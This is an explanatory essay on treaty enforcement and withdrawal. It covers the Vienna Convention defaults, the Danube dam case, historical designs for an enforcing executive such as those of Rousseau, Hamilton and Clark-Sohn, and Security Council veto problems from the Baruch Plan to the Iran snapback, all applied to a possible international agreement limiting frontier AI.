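# Enforcing binding international agreements and limiting states' right to leave them

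## What binds a state to a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments use treaties to fix borders, cut tariffs, cap arsenals and limit pollution, and researchers have recently proposed one to restrict the development of the most powerful AI systems. Within a country, someone who breaks a contract can be taken before a judge, whose orders the police will carry out. States have no police above them, so an agreement between them works only if a state that breaks it faces consequences and cannot escape them simply by leaving. Enforcement, in the broad sense, includes finding a state in breach, penalizing it, limiting withdrawal and, in the extreme case, using force.

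The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty that entered into force in 1980, sets out the general rules on how treaties begin, bind and end. Many of its rules on exit and breach are defaults that apply only where a treaty has no rule of its own, so anyone drafting an agreement can keep them or write different ones.

### How a state becomes a party

Once negotiators settle a text, their governments sign it. Most important treaties then require each state to ratify, which is the formal act of consent and in many countries needs the legislature's approval. A state that joins later usually does so by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force on the terms set in its text or, if there are none, once all the negotiating states have consented. A state counts as a party once it has given its consent and the treaty has taken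 effect for it. A state that has signed but not ratified has a narrower duty under Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to join.

A state can sign a treaty without ever becoming a party to it, as the United States has done with the Vienna Convention itself. The United States signed in April 1970, and President Nixon urged the Senate to consent to ratification in a letter included in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), but the Senate never has. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* lists China, Russia and the United Kingdom as parties and the United States only as a signatory. It has no entry for France or India.

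The convention's rules bind states outside it only where they are also customary law, meaning rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. The US State Department considers many of the provisions customary, according to the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), but it is less clear which ones are. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the text, wrote in 1966 that it was not feasible to classify each provision as either existing law or a new rule. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has since treated the articles on breach and changed circumstances as customary law in many respects.

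### What "binding" means with no world government

Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so a new parliament cannot release the country from its obligations by passing a law.

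Under international law, a state that breaks a binding promise commits a wrong, owes reparation, and exposes itself to responses that would otherwise be unlawful. None of this gives anyone the authority and the means to force a state to comply. States remain sovereign, which means they have legal authority over their own territory and affairs and answer to no superior they have not accepted. Even the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

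Governments often prefer non-binding agreements. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, points to a trend in US policy away from treaties and towards such agreements. They can still influence governments, but they are less precise and harder to enforce than treaties.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how such an agreement might end. In the pessimistic case, where the parties have no technical means of halting each other's AI development, he argues that the great powers would face only minor material pressure and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. Reputation may not be enough to hold a powerful state to its commitments. Koplow (2013), a Georgetown law professor and former special counsel for arms control at the Pentagon, describes three cases in which the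 United States openly violated binding obligations: under the Chemical Weapons Convention, under the convention on consular relations, and in its duty to pay UN dues.

### The default rules in an invented treaty

Suppose three states, Arda, Berin and Corva, agree that each may keep at most 100 long-range missiles. They ratify the treaty, and it enters into force. It has no provisions on breach or exit. A fourth state, Dalen, stays out. Some years later, Berin has secretly built 150 missiles, and Corva, worried about Dalen, wants to leave.

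Dalen's case is simple because, under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Dalen can therefore exceed the missile cap without breaching the treaty. The cap would bind Dalen only if Dalen accepted it in writing or if the cap had become customary law, and the wishes of three neighbours are not enough to make it so.

Berin has been in breach since its 101st missile. The breach is *material* because Berin has violated a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Article 60 therefore lets Arda and Corva, if they agree, suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and Berin or for everyone. If they do not agree, Arda can only suspend. It may suspend the treaty towards Berin if the breach specially affects Arda. It may suspend its own obligations altogether if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position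 of every other party. An arms cap fits that description well, so Arda may lawfully build its own 101st missile.

Berin still has a legal duty to scrap the extra missiles, but Article 60 only permits the injured states to stop keeping their own promises. This can hurt a state that breaks a trade treaty, because it loses access to markets it wanted, but in an arms treaty the injured states regain their freedom by giving up the restraint they had negotiated for. Drafters can write a stronger remedy into the treaty, since its own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60.

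Corva has a harder time leaving. Under Article 54, a party may withdraw (leave lawfully while the treaty continues for the rest) either as the treaty's terms allow or with the consent of all the parties. This treaty has no exit terms, so Corva would need every party's consent, including that of Berin, the cheating party. Under Article 56, a treaty with no provision on ending or exit allows no withdrawal unless the parties evidently meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, Corva would have to give at least twelve months' notice.

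Corva could also plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. It would have to show that Dalen's weakness was an essential basis of Corva's consent, that the parties did not foresee the change, and that the change radically transformed the extent of Corva's remaining obligations. The last condition looks the hardest to meet, because Corva's duty is still to hold no more than 100 missiles, even though performing it has become more dangerous.

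If Corva discovers Berin's missiles, it can suspend its obligations on the ground of Berin's breach, even though its real worry is Dalen. It must first notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If Berin objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement. After twelve months without one, any of them can start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. Some states, including Armenia and Belarus, joined the convention on the condition that each such dispute needs the consent of all sides before it goes to a court or to conciliators.

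Suppose finally that Corva announces it is leaving without a valid ground. A repudiation that the convention does not permit is a material breach, so Corva is still legally bound by the treaty and is in the same position as Berin. A lawful exit would free Corva from future performance, but not from liabilities it had already incurred or from duties under other international law.

### A real test on the Danube

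In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a system of dams and locks on the Danube as a joint investment. Their treaty had no provision for leaving it. Hungary stopped most of its share of the work. Czechoslovakia then prepared a substitute project on its own territory, known as Variant C, and on 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it would end the treaty six days later. That October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the water into a canal feeding its own power plant.

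In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected all five of Hungary's grounds for ending the treaty. The treaty had no provision for termination, and nothing suggested that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, so it could end only on the limited grounds in the Vienna Convention. The court held that the collapse of communism in both countries, the project's poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge did not amount to a fundamental change of circumstances, a plea it would admit "only in exceptional cases".

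Hungary's claim of material breach failed because it gave notice of termination five months before the breach occurred. Building Variant C was only preparation, and the breach came when Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube. Even if the breach had come first, Hungary's own earlier violation would have undermined its right to end the treaty.

The court also ruled against Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river. Slovakia, its successor state, defended the diversion as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state uses to push the wrongdoer back towards compliance. The court requires a countermeasure to respond to an earlier wrong by the state it targets, follow a demand to stop, and be proportionate to the injury. It found that taking most of a shared river was disproportionate. The court held both states to the treaty, though neither was performing it, but it ruled almost five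 years after the diversion.

### Refusing, cheating and leaving

Dalen, Berin and Corva stand for separate problems, and a cure for one can make another worse.

First, a state can lawfully refuse to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), so India and Pakistan did not violate it when they later tested nuclear weapons. Other states can offer inducements or apply pressure, but they cannot accuse a non-party of breach.

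Stopping states from cheating while they remain in a treaty depends on detecting violations and responding to them. None of the Biological Weapons Convention's 189 parties has ever withdrawn, but Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted a violation, and the United States and Russia now accuse each other of breaking the convention, as Finke recounts. A state that can cheat secretly has little reason to face the embarrassment of leaving.

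Unlike cheating on a treaty, leaving one can be lawful, as when the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that limited missile defences. But states can disagree about whether a country has left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and some states, including the United States, still regard it as a party in violation.

If a treaty forbids withdrawal, some states may decline to sign for fear of being trapped, and members that want to leave may violate it instead. Finke argues that an AI agreement that leaves governments too little freedom makes violation more likely, because their views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to shift faster than their views in other fields.

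### Why frontier AI raises all three

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make such a model by training it: they run a program over enormous quantities of data and adjust billions of internal numbers until the results improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). To a first approximation,

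training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of training.

For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, deliver about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is a limit on this total. It appeals to treaty drafters because large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders may be able to count. It is an imperfect proxy because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a fixed cap.

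Supporters of the strictest proposals fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and that it would endanger everyone wherever it was built. This makes non-members unusually important. A climate treaty still reduces warming if one country stays out, but if one country outside an AI treaty builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, the members' restraint will only have delayed the danger. The argument assumes that the outsider can get the chips and the expertise. Finke thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably sign, and he analyses the outsider as a deliberately pessimistic case.

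An outsider can damage a treaty even if it never succeeds, because the prospect of its success gives parties a reason to leave. Finke imagines a non-party that was well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, and starts to build a data centre. According to figures he takes from the research organisation Epoch AI, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. If a party had to give twelve months' notice under Article 56 and did so when construction began, the data centre could be finished with about eight months of the notice period left. If the builder were itself a party and the treaty forbade only the training run, the Danube judgment suggests that the half-finished data centre would count as preparation, not yet as a breach to which other parties could respond.

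Finke suggests that Article 62 would likely apply if a non-party were closing in on the lead. That seems optimistic after the Danube judgment. The article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who have read papers like his will find it hard to claim that they did not foresee this one. The treaty itself would have to provide an exit for this situation. Finke recommends including a withdrawal clause largely because such an outsider might exist, and he would leave it out if there were none.

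## An executive with power to compel states

When Berin exceeded the missile cap, no institution could make it scrap the extra missiles. Arda and Corva could respond only by no longer keeping their own promises. Since the eighteenth century, reformers have proposed to solve this problem with an executive above the states that would carry out common decisions. It would need the power to compel, meaning both the authority and the means to make a state comply against its will.

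### Saint-Pierre's federation of Europe

One of the earliest complete designs is the plan for perpetual peace that the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French clergyman, published between 1713 and 1717, some eighty years before Immanuel Kant's better-known essay on the subject. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau found the work diffuse and repetitive, and in 1761 he published a much shorter version. Rousseau also revised the list of member states and the articles of the constitution, according to C. E. Vaughan, who translated his version into English as *A Lasting Peace through the Federation of Europe* (1917). According to Classics of Strategy's commentary on the "Abstract" and "Judgment" of Saint-Pierre's project, Rousseau wanted to make the best possible case for the plan, and he kept for a separate essay his own verdict that rulers would never agree to it.

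Rousseau starts from the observation that Europe's states share a religion, trade with one another and have many other ties, but recognise no common ruler, so their closeness mostly gives them more to fight about. A federation could end this if it met four conditions, which he gives in the following order:

1. All the important powers must be members.
2. A legislative body must be able to pass laws that bind every member.
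3. The federation needs a force that can compel every member to carry out its "common resolves", both when these command something and when they forbid it.
4. It must be strong and firm enough that no member can "withdraw at his own pleasure" when it thinks its own interest clashes with the common one.

Translators word the second condition differently. Vaughan writes "Legislative Body", while the version that Classics of Strategy quotes has a judicial tribunal that can establish laws. Rousseau's assembly, the Diet, both makes the rules and settles the disputes.

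The plan fails if any one of these conditions is missing. If France stayed out, for example, it would owe the federation nothing and could offer an alliance to any member the others wanted to punish. Rousseau warns that the federation will be "nothing but an empty name" if one state can overpower the rest or if rival leagues can form easily.

Without binding laws, the Diet would be like the European congresses that Rousseau mocks, where envoys debated whether the table should be round or square. An army would then have no agreed rules to enforce, and whoever controlled it would enforce their own wishes. Without the army, the Diet could not compel states to obey its laws.

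If members could leave at will, a state that expected to lose a ruling would quit beforehand and take its soldiers and money with it. The other members would know this, so the Diet would avoid any ruling that a strong member was likely to reject. Rousseau's fourth condition is that the federation be strong enough to keep its members from leaving. His first article makes the alliance "perpetual and irrevocable", but that clause is effective only if the federation's army can force a state to stay.

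### How the federation would punish a violator

Rousseau gives nineteen powers, from the Holy Roman Emperor to the King of Sardinia, one vote each in the Diet and lets the smallest states share votes. Ten votes can adopt a measure provisionally, but after five years it needs three-quarters, or fifteen votes, to become permanent. No state can therefore block ordinary business alone, though any state can veto changes to the five founding articles, which require unanimity.

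Under the third article, every ruler keeps the territory he holds when the treaty is made and gives up all earlier claims, and the Diet arbitrates any later dispute. In return, the federation protects him against invasion and even against rebellion by his own subjects. Rousseau also calculates that rulers would save more than half of their ordinary military budgets, after paying their share of a federal army.

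Under the fourth article, a state becomes a public enemy if it refuses to carry out the Diet's decisions, prepares for war, makes a treaty hostile to the federation's aims, or takes up arms against the federation or one of its members. All the other members must then attack it together, at shared expense, until it has disarmed, obeyed the decision, made amends and paid the costs. Preparing for war is therefore a breach in itself, whereas Czechoslovakia's preparations on the Danube did not count as one.

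Whether the federation could win such a war depends on how much of Europe's strength the violator has. Let *v* be the violator's share of the members' total military strength, and *c* the fraction of everyone else's strength that actually joins the fight. The federation is the stronger side only if

*c* × (1 − *v*) > *v*.

To outmatch a violator with 20 per cent of the total strength, the federation needs its other members to contribute more than a quarter of their combined strength. If the violator has 40 per cent, they must contribute more than two-thirds. If it has half, the federation cannot outmatch it even if they contribute everything. This calculation is crude because it ignores the defender's advantage, and it has little meaning against a state with nuclear weapons.

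Rousseau thought *v* was safely low because no ruler in Europe had more than a fraction of the whole, and any two or three together would have less than half. Vaughan, who wrote his introduction during the First World War, thought both numbers had worsened. Many small states had disappeared, leaving military power with some half-dozen governments, which raised *v*. As for *c*, he saw "no chance whatever" that British, German or Russian soldiers would fight their own countrymen on the orders of a federal parliament, or even stand aside while others did.

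### Hamilton's case against laws for states

Alexander Hamilton thought that trying to compel states was a mistake. In *The Federalist 15*, written in 1787 to urge New Yorkers to adopt the proposed United States Constitution, he argued that the "great and radical vice" of the existing confederation was to make laws for governments instead of for individual people. Congress could demand men and money from the thirteen states, but it could not raise either from their citizens, and the states complied when it suited them.

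He argues that a law without a penalty amounts to "nothing more than advice or recommendation". Only a court or an army can impose a penalty, and a court can act only against people, because it cannot jail a state. If the laws apply only to states, the union must therefore either go to war over a breach or let it pass.

Three days later, in *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton argued that a union of this kind might end violently. Several states would usually be in default at once, and they would band together. A large state in default could win over its neighbours by claiming that everyone's liberty was at stake, and foreign powers would be glad to help. Hamilton expected the first war against defaulting states to dissolve the union.

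He thought a confederacy would more naturally end without a war. States that had paid their share would rarely want to fight those that had not. They would find it easier to stop paying too, and "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". He believed this was already happening in America.

Hamilton doubted that the union could ever afford an army strong enough to control the larger states and prevent both outcomes. If it could, he expected the result to be a military despotism. He proposed instead a union whose own courts and officers would deal directly with citizens.

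Hamilton was campaigning, and his evidence is mainly America's recent troubles and brief references to older confederacies. His choice between courts and armies also leaves out trade penalties and the loss of a treaty's benefits, which can hurt a state without a war. He saw nothing absurd in a league of independent nations for precisely stated purposes, with every detail of time, place and quantity fixed in advance. But he thought such a league would depend on good faith, and he noted that European governments had made many such alliances early in the eighteenth century and had broken them almost at once. His objection applies most strongly to a body that keeps issuing new orders to governments.

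### Two ways to close a laboratory

Suppose a treaty bans a dangerous kind of experiment, and a private laboratory in Berin is running one. An international agency with authority only over governments orders Berin to close the laboratory. Without refusing outright, Berin's ministers can announce an inquiry, say that their law gives them no power over a private company, or shut one building and leave the next one open. Hamilton saw the same difficulty when states failed to pay Congress. Nobody could tell whether they were unwilling or unable to pay, which left room for partisan judgments about whom to punish. If Berin keeps stalling, the agency has to ask other states to put pressure on the whole country.

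Suppose the agency also had a prosecutor and a court whose warrants Berin's police had to carry out like those of a domestic judge. The prosecutor could charge the laboratory's director, who would face prison whatever the ministers thought of the treaty. Staff and suppliers would have reason to worry too, and delay would no longer protect the laboratory. To save the director, the government would have to tell its police to stand down or its judges to ignore a valid warrant, and everyone could see it doing so.

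Hamilton relied on this difference between failing to comply and actively resisting. He expected some readers to object that a hostile state could obstruct federal law, and that the union would then have to use force after all. He replied that the state would have to break the law openly to do this, and that its own judges would probably declare the obstruction void and its own people would probably side with the union. A later essay in *The Federalist Papers* adds that the union could use each state's ordinary magistrates to carry out its laws.

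But Berin's judges and police may have no such loyalty to an international agency. The Vienna Convention bars Berin from using its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but that duty falls on the state, and Berin's police still take orders from its government. The International Criminal Court, for example, can try individuals, but it has no police force and depends on governments to make arrests.

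The advantage almost disappears if the laboratory belongs to the government. The director is then following orders, soldiers guard the gate, and the officers who should arrest her work for the government that is breaking the agreement. Prosecution therefore works well against a company that a government has failed to control, but poorly against a secret state programme. Even a union with strong courts can face organised resistance, as the American Civil War later showed. Hamilton conceded that no form of government could always prevent a conflict on that scale.

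### Clark and Sohn's world police

The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn tried to combine an overwhelming force with law that applies to individuals. Their book *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) rewrote the United Nations Charter, article by article, to abolish national armies. The historian Joseph Preston Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, calls their proposal a minimalist plan for world government, because the new institutions would deal with war and disarmament and leave most other problems to states.

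Under the plan, every country would disarm in stages over ten years, leaving a World Peace Force as the only military force on earth. World courts could try individuals, including heads of government, for breaking the disarmament laws. Clark and Sohn kept the power to compel states by allowing economic and military sanctions against a state that refused to comply, but they expected it would rarely be needed.

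Clark and Sohn would also have changed the General Assembly, where each government now appoints its delegates and has one vote. They would have distributed votes according to population and had the world's peoples elect representatives, who would not take instructions from governments. The Assembly would have the main responsibility for peace, and an Executive Council answering to it would replace the Security Council. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would have permanent seats on the Council but no veto.

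Some disputes between states are about what is fair, and a court cannot settle them by applying existing law. Clark and Sohn proposed a World Equity Tribunal for these disputes. The Assembly would elect its fifteen members for life. The tribunal would recommend a solution, and a four-fifths vote of the Assembly would make it binding. Baratta thinks even a stubborn state would find such a majority hard to defy.

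The transition may be the weakest part. Suppose the largest power starts with a million soldiers and disbands 100,000 a year, while the Peace Force recruits 50,000 a year. The Peace Force would take six years and eight months to match that power's army. Until then, the federation would depend on other national armies to restrain that power, and those armies would be shrinking too. A government that feared cheating would have good reason to delay its cuts, and if several did so, the Peace Force might never become the strongest.

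For the same reason, the plan has little room for lawful exit. A state that left in the third year would take most of its army with it, and the others would have to stop disarming. One that left after the tenth year could rearm in a world with no other national armies. Baratta's account describes no procedure for leaving. The UN Charter, which Clark and Sohn were amending, has no withdrawal clause either. But at the San Francisco conference in 1945, its drafters dropped a Uruguayan proposal to prohibit withdrawal, partly because some governments might have struggled to get permanent membership ratified at home, and they agreed that members could leave unless the Charter said otherwise. An amended Charter would therefore need an express ban on withdrawal to keep its members in.

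Governments briefly moved toward the plan. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text, named McCloy–Zorin after them, that called for general and complete disarmament in stages, a UN peace force, and inspections that no state could veto. The two governments never carried it out. Baratta, a world federalist, blames the insecurity and nationalism of a world without a common authority, followed by the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War. If he is right, the insecurity that the plan was supposed to cure helped prevent it from being carried out.

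*World Peace through Law* (Ranney 2009) gives the world federalist reply to those who find this too ambitious. It argues that when mediation fails, states can resolve a conflict only by war or by law, that war could now destroy humanity, and that the only law worth having is one that global courts and police can enforce on individuals. This explains why people might want such a system, but not how armed states could move to one safely.

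### Three models of executive power

These designs contain three models of executive power: an army that can defeat a disobedient state, courts that act on individuals, and authority to direct the members' armies.

An international army needs to be stronger than any member and any likely group of members. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* proposes a standing force of 500,000 to 1,000,000 professional volunteers, with a reserve behind it, under the authority of the General Assembly. Volunteers for an international force might be more willing than Vaughan's national contingents to act against their own countries. But China, India and the United States each have more than a million active troops, as well as nuclear weapons. Unless they disarmed first, the force could compel only weaker states. Hamilton likewise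 observed that older confederacies had rarely tried to coerce any but their weaker members. An international army that did become strong enough would raise his other worry, because no state could then resist whoever controlled it.

Courts that act on individuals need fewer soldiers, but they need police who will carry out their warrants and a public that accepts their authority. They can deal with a company or an official acting alone, but they struggle when a government protects the accused, and the international body then has to compel a state after all.

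Authority over members' forces avoids the cost of a permanent army, but it requires governments to promise troops in advance and send them when ordered, even if they dislike the war or are friendly with the target. The UN Charter adopted this model in Article 43, which requires members to make armed forces available to the Security Council under special agreements. In April 1947 the Military Staff Committee, which advises the Council, reported on general principles for these forces. As the United Nations' record of *Article 43* shows, the principles covered the forces' size and composition, each member's contribution, their readiness, their supplies and their right to pass through other countries. No state has concluded an agreement under the article. The Council can authorise willing states to fight, but it has no troops it can order into action.

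A body that directs its members' armies must also stop members from acting without it. The Charter allows regional organisations to take enforcement action only with the Security Council's authorisation and requires them to report their actions to the Council. The World Federalist Movement's *Reviving Article 109* contrasts this with two recent proposals, the Global Governance Initiative and the Board of Peace, neither of which claims to accept those limits. It argues that governments create such substitutes when the Charter's own institutions cannot act. A council that is often deadlocked may therefore lose its authority over members' forces even though its legal powers are unchanged.

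## Who decides that a state is in breach, and who can block the decision

Even a council that commands an army has to agree that a state has broken the rules before it can order anyone to act. Suppose the missile treaty between Arda, Berin and Corva had such a council, and Arda obtained a satellite photograph of what looked like Berin's 101st missile.

Inspectors have to establish what the photograph shows. Someone with the authority must then find Berin in breach, the council must choose a response, and governments must carry it out. Berin can obstruct every stage. It can turn the inspectors away, dispute the finding, argue for a milder penalty, or persuade Corva to keep trading with it in secret. But if the council can act only when all three members agree, Berin has a veto, the right to block a decision alone, simply by voting no.

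Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a proposal for a worldwide limit on AI training, distinguish enforcement that blocks a violation in advance from enforcement that responds afterwards. A response afterwards has to arrive within the breakout time, which is the time a state needs, after it stops complying, to obtain what the agreement forbids. It can prevent the violator from succeeding only if

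time to detect + time to find a breach + time to choose a response + time to carry it out < breakout time.

If Berin needs twelve months to build a decisive arsenal, and the inspection, the finding and the debate take four months each, no time remains for a penalty to have any effect.

### The Security Council under Chapter VII

Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Security Council wider legal power over states than any other international body has. The Council can order penalties that every UN member must apply, even against a state that never joined the treaty in question.

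Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The article does not mention treaty breaches. The Council could therefore penalize Dalen, which never accepted the missile cap, and leave Berin alone even if everyone agreed Berin had cheated. Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire. Article 41 covers penalties short of force, including cuts in trade, transport and diplomatic relations, and Article 42 allows military action if those are inadequate.

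Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen members' votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can block penalties against itself.

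The Council never got the troops it was meant to have under Article 43, because in 1947 the permanent members' chiefs of staff could not agree on what each country would contribute. The Soviet Union wanted equal contributions from all five, while the others wanted each to send the kinds of forces it was best able to provide. They also disagreed about bases. In 1950 the Council could therefore only recommend that members help defend South Korea, and it could do so only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

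### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed removing the veto for atomic energy alone. The UN General Assembly had created an Atomic Energy Commission that January, made up of the Security Council's eleven members at the time and Canada. The proposal grew out of a March 1946 report named after Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did the most to shape the report, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

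The report envisaged an international authority that would own and run everything dangerous, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Countries could carry out only harmless activities, such as making radioactive tracers for research, and only with a licence from the authority. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, this would have made verification fairly simple. A country would be in violation just by owning an enrichment plant, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out what the government meant to do with it.

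President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added automatic punishment. His speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, names five violations:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. possessing or separating material suitable for one;
3. seizing a plant that the authority owned or had licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the authority's work;
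5. running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

The treaty would fix penalties for each violation in advance, and Baruch also suggested that the UN could punish individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, then under way. No permanent member could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch justified this limit on the veto by the short time available to act. Another country might need several years to make a bomb from nothing, but he estimated that a country that seized the authority's plant on its territory might need only twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

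Baruch left the severity of the penalties to the negotiators and did not say whose forces would carry them out after a vote. Acheson objected that the veto clause added nothing, because only a war could punish a great power, and that it would wreck any chance of Soviet agreement. Time's *international faces to the sun*, a report from the period, describes delegates from other governments privately criticising the clause as "unrealistic".

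Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, described it to Washington as an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Governments would have had three months to destroy their bombs once the agreement took effect. They would have punished violators under their own laws, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have kept their veto.

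The two sides also disagreed about whether disarmament or international control should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a control system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium deposits to foreign surveyors while the United States was still armed. Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them.

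On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan in a closed meeting. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, attributes the rejection to the plan's voting rule, under which decisions would be made by a majority that the United States controlled. The commission's vote on 30 December 1946 fits this account. Ten members supported a report based on Baruch's plan, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A summary in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* lists findings in line with the plan: an international agency would manage the crucial plants, and the treaty would ban any veto that protected a wilful violator. But the report then went to the Security Council, where members could still use the veto. The Soviet Union used its veto in June 1948 to block approval of the commission's work, and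 it tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about how much the veto clause mattered. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks the other demanded, and critics of American policy add that the stages in Baruch's plan would have prolonged the American monopoly. David Holloway, who has studied the Soviet bomb programme, stresses that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* support him to some extent, showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Dropping the veto clause would probably not have saved the plan, but it would have taken away a Soviet argument that other governments found reasonable.

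### Syria before two agencies

Later treaties kept the veto but let specialised agencies find a breach without it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors can find by a simple majority that a state has violated its safeguards agreement, under which inspectors account for its nuclear material. The agency's statute requires the board to call for a remedy and report the state to the Security Council. The board can do little more by itself than cut off technical help, ask for the return of supplied materials and suspend membership rights.

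In June 2011 the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council for secretly building a reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Seventeen members voted in favour, six, including Russia and China, voted against, and eleven abstained. The Security Council took no action.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has more steps before a case reaches the Council. Under Article XII, if a state ignores a request to correct a violation, the conference of all parties can restrict or suspend that state's rights. If the violation could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures to its members, and it must refer especially grave cases to the UN. The conference tries to decide by consensus, but a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, so no member has a veto.

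Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. The Security Council endorsed a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons and threatened Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply. But the Council would have to pass another resolution to impose those measures, and Russia could veto it.

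In 2015 the Council created a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that administers the convention, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and that autumn Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, which ended its investigation.

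In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks. In April 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and hold office.

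The convention's procedure therefore produced an official finding and a penalty that Russia could not veto, but the penalty came four years after the attacks and did little harm to a government fighting for survival. Bashar al-Assad's government never made a full declaration, and Syria began to cooperate properly only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

### A veto that works in reverse

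The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, tried to keep the Security Council's power to impose sanctions while removing the risk of a veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. If Iran later cheated, Russia or China could veto an ordinary proposal to restore them. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would restore them.

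Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, explain the procedure, known as the snapback, from the text of Resolution 2231:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days the Council must vote on a draft that would *keep the sanctions off*. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
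3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

The draft needs nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive resolution. A single permanent member can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing it, and any seven of the fifteen members can do so by not voting for it. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to keep the sanctions from returning.

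The snapback procedure in the Iran nuclear deal did not require a neutral finding of breach, and it left room for argument about who could start it. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in 2020. It argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it a permanent right to do this (United Nations, 2020). Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members rejected the claim, and the Council's president took no action.

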